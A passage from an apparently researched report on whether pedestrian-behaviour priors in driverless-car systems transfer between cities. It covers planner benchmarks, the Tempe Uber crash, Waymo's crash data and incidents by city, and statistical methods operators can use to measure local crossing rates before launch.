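The experiment may also have hidden a larger difference, like the one Sueur and colleagues found between Strasbourg and Inuyama. No gap in the simulator was longer than 8.5 seconds, so a participant who would normally wait for a 16-second gap, as people did in Inuyama, had to accept a much shorter one.

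Predictions of who would use the zebra crossing transferred less well. The neural network's accuracy fell from 94% to 91%, so its share of wrong predictions rose from about 6% to 9%. A random forest lost more accuracy under the same change of country. When trained in Germany, it was right 82.7% of the time in Japan, compared with 91.6% when trained in Japan, so its error rate roughly doubled.

Path prediction lost accuracy in only one direction, from Germany to Japan. The figures in the table come from splitting the data by trial, so the same person could appear in both the training and the test data. When the team split it by participant instead, the error on Japanese paths was 0.84 m with local training and 1.21 m with German training. The increase is a little over 40% with either method. (Comparing 0.67 m with 1.21 m would mix the two methods and make the loss look twice as large.)

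Nearly all of the extra error came from people who crossed without using the zebra crossing. The model's error for them rose from 0.68 to 1.38 m in the split by trial, while its error for people who used the crossing stayed at 0.63 m. German participants who didn't use the crossing still tended to walk closer to it than Japanese participants did, and some changed their minds partway across. Japanese participants mostly chose a route before stepping out and kept to it. The German-trained model probably predicted too often that they would veer towards the crossing.

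Most of this loss disappeared when the model also received measurements from the moment the person entered the road, such as their distance from the zebra crossing and from the nearest cars. But with the half-second delay and firm braking assumed earlier, a car at 30 km/h needs about 9 m to stop, so a prediction that becomes accurate only when someone steps out comes too late for a closer car to stop before reaching them.

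None of these tasks measures how often people decide to cross, because every participant had to reach the other side. The results show only when and where people cross. For a driving system, the results from the virtual street are good evidence that some cues carry over between countries, but weak evidence about base rates.

### Whole planners in five new cities

A crossing predictor is only one part of a driving system, and a good planner might make up for its mistakes. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five planners that use the public nuPlan dataset, recorded in North America and Singapore. They built 1,182 new scenarios from drone recordings in Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco, with far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan usually contains. The planners received the positions of nearby road users directly, so camera errors did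 not affect the results.

PDM-Closed follows hand-written rules. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner imitate human drivers, and PLUTO adds a layer of rules to imitation. CaRL uses reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress, safety and comfort. In the main test, other road users replayed their recorded movements whatever the planner did. Each planner got a combined score out of 100 for safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. The most serious safety violations reduced a scenario's score to zero.

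| Driver | nuPlan places | All new cities | Munich | San Francisco | Scenarios without an at-fault collision | Progress compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 96.4 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 100% | 99% |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 72.6 | 57.6 | 86.5 | 89.25% | 83% |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 48.1 | 57.0 | 77.8 | 89.25% | 50% |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 37.5 | 21.5 | 36.8 | 78.93% | 49% |
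| PLUTO | 92.9 | 36.7 | 45.6 | 59.5 | 88.98% | 39% |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 40.3 | 86.04% | 36% |

In familiar places, the scores of the five planners were within 10 points of each other. In the new cities they ranged from 34 to 73, so a ranking from the home test would have been little help in choosing a planner for Munich. (The human's perfect collision record is partly a product of selection, because the team removed scenarios in which the recorded car was at fault.)

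CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed came mainly from making more progress, not from driving more safely. The two had the same collision-free rate, 89.25%, which means each was at fault in a collision in about 127 of the 1,182 scenarios. They also scored almost the same on keeping enough time before a possible collision. But PDM-Closed covered only about half the distance that the human driver did, and in a third of scenarios it covered less than a fifth.

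When a simple car-following model controlled the other vehicles, so that they could react, CaRL was less safe than PDM-Closed. Its collision-free rate was 84.43%, compared with 90.10% for PDM-Closed. That is roughly 184 scenarios with an at-fault collision for CaRL and 117 for PDM-Closed. CaRL still had the higher overall score, 70.3 to 49.9. An operator deciding where to run cars without a human should look at the collision figures before the overall score.

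The low progress here has causes other than too high a prior for crossing. Several planners got stuck behind parked vehicles because they didn't use the opposite lane, and in one scenario Diffusion Planner stopped on an empty road. Too high a prior would also reduce progress, because the planner would keep waiting for people who were never going to step out. The published collision rates don't separate pedestrians from cars, so we can't tell how many of the failures involved pedestrians.

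The team also had to change the scoring for the new cities. Under nuPlan's usual thresholds, the recorded human drivers scored only about 65, mostly because the rules penalised ordinary manoeuvres on crowded, narrow streets. The team relaxed several limits, which raised the human score to about 91. For example, it cut the minimum time to collision from 1 second to 0.5 seconds and let a car go up to 3 m outside the drivable area, instead of 0.3 m, before counting a violation.

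The limits needed some adjustment, since a test that fails competent local drivers measures the wrong thing. But limits loose enough for every recorded human driver to pass may also allow a planner to drive too close to a pedestrian. The planners' scores fell this much even with the looser limits, so they would probably have fallen further with the original ones.

### Why these losses are hard to attribute

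Diffusion Planner scored 36.8 in San Francisco, about the same as its 37.5 across all five cities. An unfamiliar American site was as hard for it as the average new site, so foreign norms, such as the behavior of German pedestrians, aren't needed to explain its loss. PDM-Closed and CaRL did much better in San Francisco than in Germany, but norms may not be the reason, because the sites also differ in layout and crowding. Canevaro and colleagues leave separating the effects of road layout, density and driving norms to future work.

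The recordings also cover only one location in each of the five cities, and corners within a single city can differ as much as cities do. Sindelfingen supplied 490 of the scenarios, or 41%. If each city counted equally, CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed would shrink from 24.5 points to 17.5. The two were practically tied in Munich. The scenarios also aren't independent, because the 18-second clips overlap and one clip can yield several scenarios, each following a different car past the same pedestrians.

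The datasets also differ in how they were recorded. Sensors on a car miss people hidden behind other vehicles, while a drone overhead usually records them. The input to a planner trained on nuPlan would therefore contain more pedestrians when it came from the drone footage, even if the street and people's behavior were the same. That would look like a change in exposure or in the base rate.

How simulated traffic behaves can affect a planner's score as much as the location does. With nothing else changed, PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 36.7 to 63.0 when the simulator made the other vehicles react to it.

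### What would isolate the base rate

A cleaner test would use scenes from one dataset and change only how they are split between training and testing. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 45,000 scenarios from Waymo's public motion data. When models were trained on most road layouts and tested on unusual ones, the average error in a vehicle's predicted final position was 13% higher than on familiar layouts. With a random split, the difference was 0.6%. The format and quality of the data were the same throughout, so a change in road layout can make predictions less accurate even when the sensors and labels stay the same. The split doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of layout, though, because the unusual layouts were mostly long, straight corridors, which probably had faster traffic too.

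The same method would work for pedestrians, with scenes held out by crossing rate. Navarro's team hasn't built such a split but lists transfer between regions as a possible addition.

Simulation allows even tighter control. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, and differ by one deliberate change. In one type of pair, the change is a small group of people walking along the car's lane. For these pairs, SimLingo, a driving model based on a vision-language model, scored 98.5 out of 100 on the ordinary routes and 19.7 on the changed ones, where it collided in 87% of cases. Scores fell much less for a group of changes that includes crowds standing on the pavement, which the car should drive past.

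These pairs identify the cause of a failure much better than a comparison of two cities. They still don't isolate a base rate, because walking in the lane is a new behaviour for these models rather than a familiar one that has become more common. A paired test of base rates would keep the same simulated pedestrians, with the same movements before they decide whether to step out, and change only how many do.

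A test in a new place can accidentally change both the map and how drivers behave. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) first moved a simulated pedestrian, rather than a car, to a new map with similar traffic. The pedestrian crossed successfully about as often as before, though somewhat less safely. It then had few collisions in a second location, but both the map and the traffic were different there. Because drivers there were more cooperative, we can infer little from this about how the pedestrian would do where drivers yield less.

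The simplest way to isolate the effect of the base rate is to resample recorded footage. In an invented example, 10% of pedestrians in the home city cross, and the model's average predicted chance of crossing is also 10%. In the new city, 30% cross but the average prediction is only 13%, a shortfall of 17 percentage points. The operator then randomly samples clips of crossers and waiters separately from the home footage, so that 30% of the combined sample shows a crossing. If the average prediction on this sample is 18%, the base rate accounts for 12 points of the shortfall, because the crossers and waiters are still the same kinds of people as before. The other 5 points come from other differences in the new city.

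The test requires both cities to use the same cameras and the same rules for what counts as an encounter. The operator should also resample separately within each context, such as people who arrive on red at a long signal. Otherwise, raising the share of crossers could also raise the share of clips with a green light, and the test would again change two things at once.

Retiming a signal allows a similar test on a real street. If the city shortens the walk phase at a junction, more people may cross against the signal, while the road, the cameras and most of the pedestrians stay the same. An operator with footage from before and after the change could check whether the model's probabilities still matched how often people crossed. People might also hurry more or wait closer to the kerb, so the operator would have to check whether the cues had changed too.

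## What does the road record of driverless cars in new places show?

Driverless cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. Their crash records reflect the whole system, including any wrong priors in it. But the pedestrian death that investigators have documented in the most detail happened on a route the cars had driven thousands of times.

### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe was travelling at 44 mph when it detected her. That was 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was a little over 100 m away. With the delay and braking assumed earlier for a car, it needed about 40 m to stop. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the software made of her:

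| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
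| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. It delayed braking for one second, then sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow gradually, but the car hit her at 39 mph.

According to the NTSB, the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This goes further than the rule described earlier about the goals of pedestrians away from crosswalks, because the investigators imply that the missing crosswalk also made the software less likely to recognise a person. They don't describe how. If the software used location as evidence of what an object was, its design included a very low prior for pedestrians on that part of the road, and five seconds of sensor data did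 not overcome it.

Uber's fleet had driven the route in Tempe, an 11.2-mile loop, about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, so this was not a new place for these cars. In the previous ten years, that stretch of N. Mill Avenue had no recorded pedestrian deaths or injuries. A wrong assumption about pedestrians can last through a lot of local driving if the behaviour that contradicts it is rare or nobody checks for it.

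The assumption was only one of several failures. Uber's software would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe, and Uber had set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the test software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real results might have been worse, but it suggests that better braking could have saved her even if the prediction was wrong.

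The human operator was the last safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB names her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and faults Uber for poor oversight and not managing the known limits of its software. An attentive operator would probably have had time to react.

Uber later ran the crash data through a newer version of its software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said this version recognised a pedestrian from 88 m away, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. By then Uber had also changed how the software tracked objects and handled emergencies, so the result doesn't show how much the crosswalk assumption contributed.

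### Waymo's record, city by city

Waymo has published far more evidence about new cities than any other operator. It offered driverless rides in five cities in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). A year later it was in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

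Waymo has released crash data for 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. All of these miles come from the original five areas, so the comparison leaves out the ten newer ones. Austin and Atlanta, the newest of the five, account for 11% of the miles. Waymo (2026) notes that Atlanta entered the analysis only in June 2026, although the public could already ride there in November 2025.

The best outside check is a July 2026 study from IIHS, a research group that US insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies must file after a crash and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the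 results by city. The last column of the table shows them beside Waymo's own figures for injury crashes.

| Area | Driverless miles, millions | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers, injury crashes per million miles | Difference (Waymo) | Difference, all police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
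| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | Not included |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, but the two analyses disagree about San Francisco and Austin, partly because the last column includes crashes in which nobody was hurt. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the weaker San Francisco result may come from inconsistent standards for which crashes count as reportable. Waymo had only begun limited operation in Austin in 2024, so the 4% increase there is the closest the study comes to an early result from a new city. The sample was small, and later figures for Austin are much better. The cars may have improved there, or the early number may have been mostly noise.

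Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. In San Francisco, human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile as in Phoenix, but Waymo's cars have only 1.2 times as many. This is good evidence that the cars cope with busier streets, though minor crashes seem more common in San Francisco, judging by the rates for all crashes quoted earlier.

### Who the human drivers are

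The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most, and assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. It doesn't adjust for time of day, though crashes are more common late at night. It also doesn't compare its cars with taxi drivers or sober, attentive drivers, because nobody has good mileage figures for those groups.

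This is a reasonable way to measure whether the cars make streets safer than they are now, but a less useful way to find out whether a car predicts pedestrians well. A texting driver may know very well how people behave at a local crossing and still hit someone. A car that never gets distracted could have a worse prior than that driver and a much lower crash rate.

### Pedestrians in the crash data

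Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian. It estimates that human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 93%. That estimate includes a correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the human figure would be about 63 and the reduction 89%. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The same data can't confirm that the result holds in each city. At Waymo's average rate, we would expect 0.8 pedestrian injury crashes in Austin and Atlanta combined. Even if the true rate there were three times the average, the chance of seeing none would be about 10%. The main evidence about pedestrians in newer places is therefore single incidents, which need to be interpreted cautiously because the company often supplies most of the details.

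In Dallas, a man was hit and killed while crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk at about 11:30 p.m. Police said a human-driven vehicle struck him first and pushed him into a Waymo travelling the other way, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* reports Waymo's statement that its car had detected him in advance and slowed to about 5 mph, and that he hit its left rear. If Waymo's account is right, the car reacted to the same kind of crossing that Uber's software had failed to predict in Tempe.

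A crash in Denver in August 2026 raises the opposite concern. Waymo was running empty cars there before opening to the public. One of them stopped at an intersection with no marked crosswalk, and a driver behind rear-ended another car and pushed it into the Waymo. According to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, the company said its car was yielding to a pedestrian waiting to cross. Both drivers thought the Waymo had stopped for no reason, and one told a reporter that they saw nobody crossing. Police cited the driver who caused the collision for following too closely.

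Colorado law requires drivers to yield at unmarked crosswalks as well as marked ones, so on Waymo's account the stop was correct. But if local drivers rarely stop for people waiting at the kerb, they won't expect the car in front to stop either. An operator that moves to a new city therefore needs to know how often drivers there yield, as well as how often pedestrians cross.

The crash that raises the most serious question about pedestrian behaviour happened in a city where Waymo already had a lot of experience. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old who was crossing mid-block near a school in Santa Monica, in the Los Angeles area, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). NHTSA notes that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo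 Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) reports Waymo's account that the child came out from behind a double-parked SUV and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The child's injuries were minor.

The car evidently braked hard once it could detect the child. Whether it should have been going 17 mph depends on how likely a child was to step out. The stopping-distance formula implies that a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped in the distance this one took to slow to 6 mph. Losing 2 mph matters little on a street where children are likely to step out from between parked cars, but a car that slowed this much beside every parked SUV in Los Angeles would be very slow. To slow down at the right times, the software has to distinguish a school street at 8:30 a.m. from the same street at noon.

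### School buses, floods and closed freeways

Waymo's cars have had other failures in new settings, most of which have little to do with predicting pedestrians. The table sorts these failures by how much pedestrian behaviour was involved.

| What the cars did | Where | Role of pedestrian behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Passed stopped school buses | Austin and Atlanta | Some: children may be crossing, and in one case a student was |
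| Drove into flooded streets | Texas and Georgia | None |
| Entered closed freeway work zones | Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area | Some: there are workers on foot, though Waymo reports no injuries |
| Tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic | San Francisco | None |

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars and Atlanta schools recorded six, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo had updated its whole fleet's software by November 2025, but NHTSA says that most of the incidents happened after that. In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the fix had worked. Waymo says it has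 received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the NTSB has a separate investigation.

The stop-arm law in effect builds in a prior that a child may be about to come around the bus, so drivers must wait even if they can't see one. NHTSA describes a defect in which cars slowed or stopped and then drove past the bus. A system might do that if it gave more weight to an apparently empty road than to the signal from the bus, but the agency has not established the cause, and the software may simply have applied the rule incorrectly. It is also unclear whether moving to new cities contributed, because Phoenix and Los Angeles have school buses too, and violations there may have gone uncounted.

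In May 2026, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and because its cars tended to drive into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). It had issued a recall over the same problem two weeks earlier. Heavy rain in a new region exposed a weakness in how the cars assessed the road, which pedestrian counts would not have predicted.

The freeway failures happened even though Waymo had tried to fix them. It began freeway rides in California in November 2025, paused them in May 2026, issued a recall in June and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The recall followed 13 incidents in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs or entered closed work zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

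On November 5, three more cars drove into a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from all state freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban also covers driverless testing and lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

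CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard", partly because there were construction workers in the closures. The cars failed to recognise or respect the closures, but nobody has shown that they misjudged what a worker would do. A car that misses the signs may still treat the work zone as an ordinary freeway, and so use the wrong prior for people on foot, who are very rare in an open freeway lane and common in a closed one.

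### Other operators

Among companies other than Waymo, Teoh and colleagues found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving all the rest. They could not calculate crash rates for these companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, and without mileage the counts don't show whether a record is good or bad. Zoox's history of needless hard braking, described earlier, shows that its cars have had trouble around cyclists and pedestrians, but not how often.

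Tesla's record is newer still. NHTSA opened an investigation into the company's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). An investigation opened that early doesn't measure how safely the cars drive around pedestrians.

The public record is also somewhat selective. Cruise lost its California permits to test cars without a driver and to carry passengers without one, according to the California State Assembly. Waymo's figures come from a company that stayed on the road and chose to publish, so they don't show what a typical operator would achieve in a new city.

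### Does the record show that transfer works?

Considerable evidence supports the favourable reading. Waymo's cars have had low injury rates in five metropolitan areas in four states, and the rates in Austin and Atlanta are about the same as in the cities where the company started. If local pedestrians regularly surprised the cars, more pedestrians would probably have been hurt. The *Los Angeles Times* found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling as the fleet grew, even though the number of crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year.

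Moving between American cities might be fairly easy for driverless cars, plausibly because crossing rates already differ enormously from corner to corner within one city, as the Washington counts showed. A company that has driven 80 million miles around San Francisco Bay has probably encountered patient and impatient crowds, short and long walk phases, and many people crossing mid-block. A new city may then be mostly a different mix of familiar situations.

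But none of these launches was a zero-shot test. In Denver, Waymo first mapped the city with employees behind the wheel in September 2025, then sent the cars out empty, and planned to admit the public before the end of 2026. That gave it about a year to find and fix local problems. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads a limitation of the data. Waymo also chooses the cities and the areas within them. Good results after this much preparation are evidence for both the preparation and the model, and we can't tell from the crash rates how much each contributed.

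Injury crashes are also a coarse measure of how well a car predicts what pedestrians will do. The count misses a car that waits too long for people who never cross, or one that brakes late but just in time. The US record is even weaker evidence about a move abroad, because all five areas in Waymo's comparison are American. The comparison therefore doesn't test a change like the one between Nagoya and Strasbourg.

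On balance, the record supports only the narrow conclusion that one well-prepared operator can move between American cities without a visible rise in pedestrian injuries. The freeway failures suggest that a new road type can be harder than a new city. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway work zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area, which supply 64% of the miles in its safety data. An operator that treated only new cities as new places would have scrutinized those freeways too little.

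## How can an operator measure local base rates before launch?

Before launch, while people still drive its cars, an operator can count how often local pedestrians step into the road. In Denver, Waymo allowed about a year between its first mapping drives and its planned public launch, and an operator could use a period like that for counting. Traffic engineers have long counted pedestrians, and the statistical methods are mostly standard.

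### What to count

The event should be something the vehicle must react to, such as "steps into the vehicle's path within three seconds". The time window should suit the vehicle. A loaded truck at 65 mph must commit to braking about four seconds before it reaches a pedestrian, so a three-second window would miss some of the people it has to brake for.

The denominator should include everyone who could have stepped out, for example every person within a set distance of the vehicle's path at the vehicle's last chance to brake. The operator should fix both definitions before anyone watches the video. Otherwise the people coding it may notice pedestrians who move and overlook those who stand still, which would make the rate too high.

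Some cases are still ambiguous, such as a person who steps off the kerb and then back. In *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction Data Dictionary and Analysis Protocol*, Mabry, Wotring and colleagues (2024) had coders record where the pedestrian was, where they looked and what they did before, during and after the interaction. An operator with this much detail can change its definition of "crossing" later without coding all the video again.

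Next, the operator divides its planned service area into contexts, using features such as road type, signal timing, medians and lighting. Even a small feature, such as a button for requesting a green light, can matter. In Utah, many of the people who crossed against the signal had not pressed the button, while the sites in Strasbourg and Nagoya had no buttons, according to *Decision-making processes underlying pedestrian behaviours at signalised crossings*. Freeway shoulders, work zones and truck-stop lots each need their own context.

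### When and where to count

The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Monitoring Guide* (2022, last revised in April 2026) is a manual for American agencies that count traffic, including pedestrians. Because traffic varies by hour, weekday, season and place, the guide recommends short counts at many sites and continuous counts at a few. The short counts cover more places, and the continuous counts show how traffic at a typical site changes over the year. *Exploring Pedestrian Counting Procedures* (Nordback, Kothuri and colleagues, 2016) adds that short counts should last several days or weeks and rotate around the network.

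These manuals are mainly about counting how many people walk past, but the same schedule works for counting how many step into the road. The Federal Highway Administration (2014) used a lighter schedule in its own study of crossing behaviour in Washington. At the second group of sites, it coded about an hour and a half of video per site on each of four days, all between February 24 and March 2 and between 7 a.m. and 5 p.m. That may be enough to compare crosswalks, but a robotaxi operator would learn nothing from it about summer evenings or the time when bars close.

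Night data can be sparse even when researchers set out to collect it. Takken and You recorded their own night-time footage in Amsterdam between 10:30 and 11:30 p.m. on a single Thursday in May. The footage is useful for testing how well a model works in the dark, but one hour is too little to establish how often people cross at night.

Operators need separate counts for events. Suppose 10% of pedestrians on a street near a stadium step out into the road on match nights and 2% do on other nights. With 20 matches a year, the average over all nights is 2.4%, which is far too low for match nights. School drop-off, street markets and road closures can cause the same problem.

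### The bias in each source

No single source covers everything, and each tends to be wrong in its own way.

| Source | What it records well | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's cars, with human drivers | Encounters from the vehicle's own viewpoint | Routes may avoid difficult streets, and parked vehicles hide some people |
| Fixed cameras | Everyone at one site, at any hour | They cover few sites and include people who cross an empty road |
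| Public dashcam video | Many cities, at low cost | Uploaders choose what to film and share |
| Observers at the kerb | Details that a camera misses | Shifts are short, and people may behave better when somebody is watching |

Route choice is probably the easiest bias to overlook, because the operator's own cars seem like the most relevant source. In a hypothetical city, 20% of encounters in the planned service area would be on difficult streets, where 10% of pedestrians step out. The rate elsewhere is 2%, so the overall rate is 3.6%. If the test routes mostly avoid the difficult streets and only 5% of recorded encounters happen there, the operator measures 2.4%. More driving on the same routes won't fix this. Uber's cars drove one loop in Tempe about 50,000 times, which gave the company little information about the rest of the city.

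A better plan is to pick routes at random from the trips customers are likely to request, then weight each context by its expected share of encounters. Drivers need to follow those routes even when traffic is bad.

Collecting the data with human-driven cars introduces another bias. If pedestrians learn that a driverless car always yields, they may step out in front of it more often than they did in front of the human-driven cars. The operator can't fully measure this effect before launch, so it has to keep counting how often pedestrians step out after launch.

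Public video offers more footage than an operator could film in a new city. In *CROWD*, Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy (2026) indexed 36,204 hours of ordinary dashcam driving from 10,538 places. They warn that it is a convenience sample, so a difference between two cities may come from who uploads video there rather than from how people behave. Most of the footage shows daytime driving, and they excluded crashes. Only 520 of the places have at least five hours of footage. An operator can use video like this to decide where to look first, but shouldn't take the final rate from it.

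Waymo researchers Campolettano, Scanlon and Victor used dashcam data for a related purpose in *Representative Pedestrian Collision Injury Risk Distributions for a Dense-Urban US ODD*. They chose it because few crash records show how the car and the pedestrian were moving before impact.

### How many observations are enough?

For a rate *p* and a margin of error *d*, the number of independent observations needed for 95% confidence is

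$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

To measure a 2% rate to within half a percentage point, the operator needs 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005², or about 3,000 encounters. A car would collect them in 300 miles in the downtown from the earlier example, where it has 10 encounters a mile, but would need 30,000 miles in the suburb, where it has one every 10 miles.

Pedestrians often don't act independently, though. *Crossing Behaviour of Social Groups* (2017) tracked pairs at an intersection without signals and found that a leader finished judging the traffic first and decided to cross, and the companion followed. A pair like that is closer to one decision than two. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by

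$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the average group size and *ρ* measures how alike the members behave, from 0 if they decide independently to 1 if they always do the same thing. With groups of three and a *ρ* of 0.5, the operator needs about 6,000 people instead of 3,000. If the members always act together, it needs 9,000.

Other factors, such as a late bus or a rainy afternoon, can also make observations correlated. A simple way to allow for this is to resample whole days of data, rather than individual people, and see how much the rate varies. Similarly, Alam and colleagues recommend resampling their videos by uploader, because clips from one source resemble each other.

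On a freeway, an operator may record 300 people on the shoulder and see none of them step into a lane. The true rate could still be as high as about 1%, so the record should give the interval and not just "0%".

### Checking the labels

A small labelling error can greatly distort the measured rate of a rare event. If 2% of people cross and coders mistakenly mark 1% of the others as crossing, the measured rate is about 3%. A larger sample will not reduce that error.

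The Federal Highway Administration checked its video coding by sending observers to three of the Washington sites for three 15-minute periods each. The observers and video coders agreed on 98.5% of crossings. The largest disagreement was at H Street and Connecticut Avenue, where the observers counted 81 crossings in one period and the video coders counted 75. The agency suspects that the video count was more accurate, because coders could slow the footage down when many people crossed at once.

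An audit's error rate also needs an interval. Alam and colleagues rechecked the time-of-day labels on 225 clips and found no errors, but the 95% interval for the error rate ran up to 1.7%. An operator that checked 225 crossing labels and found no errors couldn't rule out an error rate almost as large as a 2% base rate.

Software that finds people in the video can also introduce errors. In the same project, the detector found 77% of the people in a sample of frames. Such misses change the base rate only if the software finds people who cross and people who wait at different rates. Suppose it finds 95% of the people who step into the road, where they are in plain view, and 77% of those who wait beside parked cars. A true rate of 2% would then be measured as 2.5%, an error as large as the half-point margin. Nordback and colleagues recommend testing counting equipment at installation and regularly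 afterwards, and calculating a correction for people hidden behind others.

### When the home-city prior meets local data

An operator usually already has a rate from its home city. A beta distribution is a convenient way to combine that rate with local counts. Beta(2, 98) acts like 100 earlier observations in which 2 people crossed, so its average is 2%.

Suppose the operator then watches 60 people at a corner in the new city and 12 of them cross. To combine the two, it adds the counts:

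$$\frac{2+12}{100+60} = 8.75\%$$

If the true local rate is 20%, as the 60 observations suggest, this estimate is less than half the true rate. Its 95% interval, about 5% to 14%, doesn't include 20%. The error comes from the prior, which counts 100 people from another city as if they had been observed at this corner. With the prior at full weight, the operator would need about 800 local observations at the 20% rate to bring the estimate up to 18%.

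If the operator cuts the prior's weight to a tenth, it becomes Beta(0.2, 9.8), and the estimate is 12.2/70, or 17.4%. The interval widens to roughly 9.5% to 27%, which includes the true rate.

The weight given to the home data should depend on how much rates differ between places, not on how many people the operator counted at home. With 10,000 home observations at full weight, the 12 crossings would move the estimate only from 2.0% to 2.1%. The operator should also choose the weight before it sees the local data. Otherwise, it could keep adjusting the weight until it got the rate it wanted.

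### Testing for a conflict

An operator can check whether the prior and the local data are compatible before combining them. *Checking for prior-data conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) distinguishes two ways a Bayesian analysis can fail. The model of how the data arise can be wrong, for instance because it treats people in a group as independent, or the prior can favour values that the data make implausible. Collecting enough data will eventually correct for a bad prior but not for a wrong model.

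For the second problem, Evans and Moshonov propose calculating what data the prior predicts, then checking how surprising the real data are. Under Beta(2, 98), an operator that watches 60 people should expect 1.2 crossings on average. The probability of 12 or more is about one in 28,000. The probability of 5 or more is only 3%, so the operator could have noticed the conflict between the prior and the data much sooner.

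A conflict with the prior doesn't necessarily mean the prior is wrong. If eight of the 12 people crossed together behind one leader, the calculation overstates how surprising the observation is, so the operator should count groups instead of people before discarding the prior.

### Borrowing strength from similar corners

Twelve types of street and four periods of the day make 48 contexts. At 3,000 independent observations each, that is 144,000 in total, and many contexts would still contain corners that behave differently. Partial pooling reduces the amount of data needed by letting each corner borrow from others like it. The estimate for a corner is

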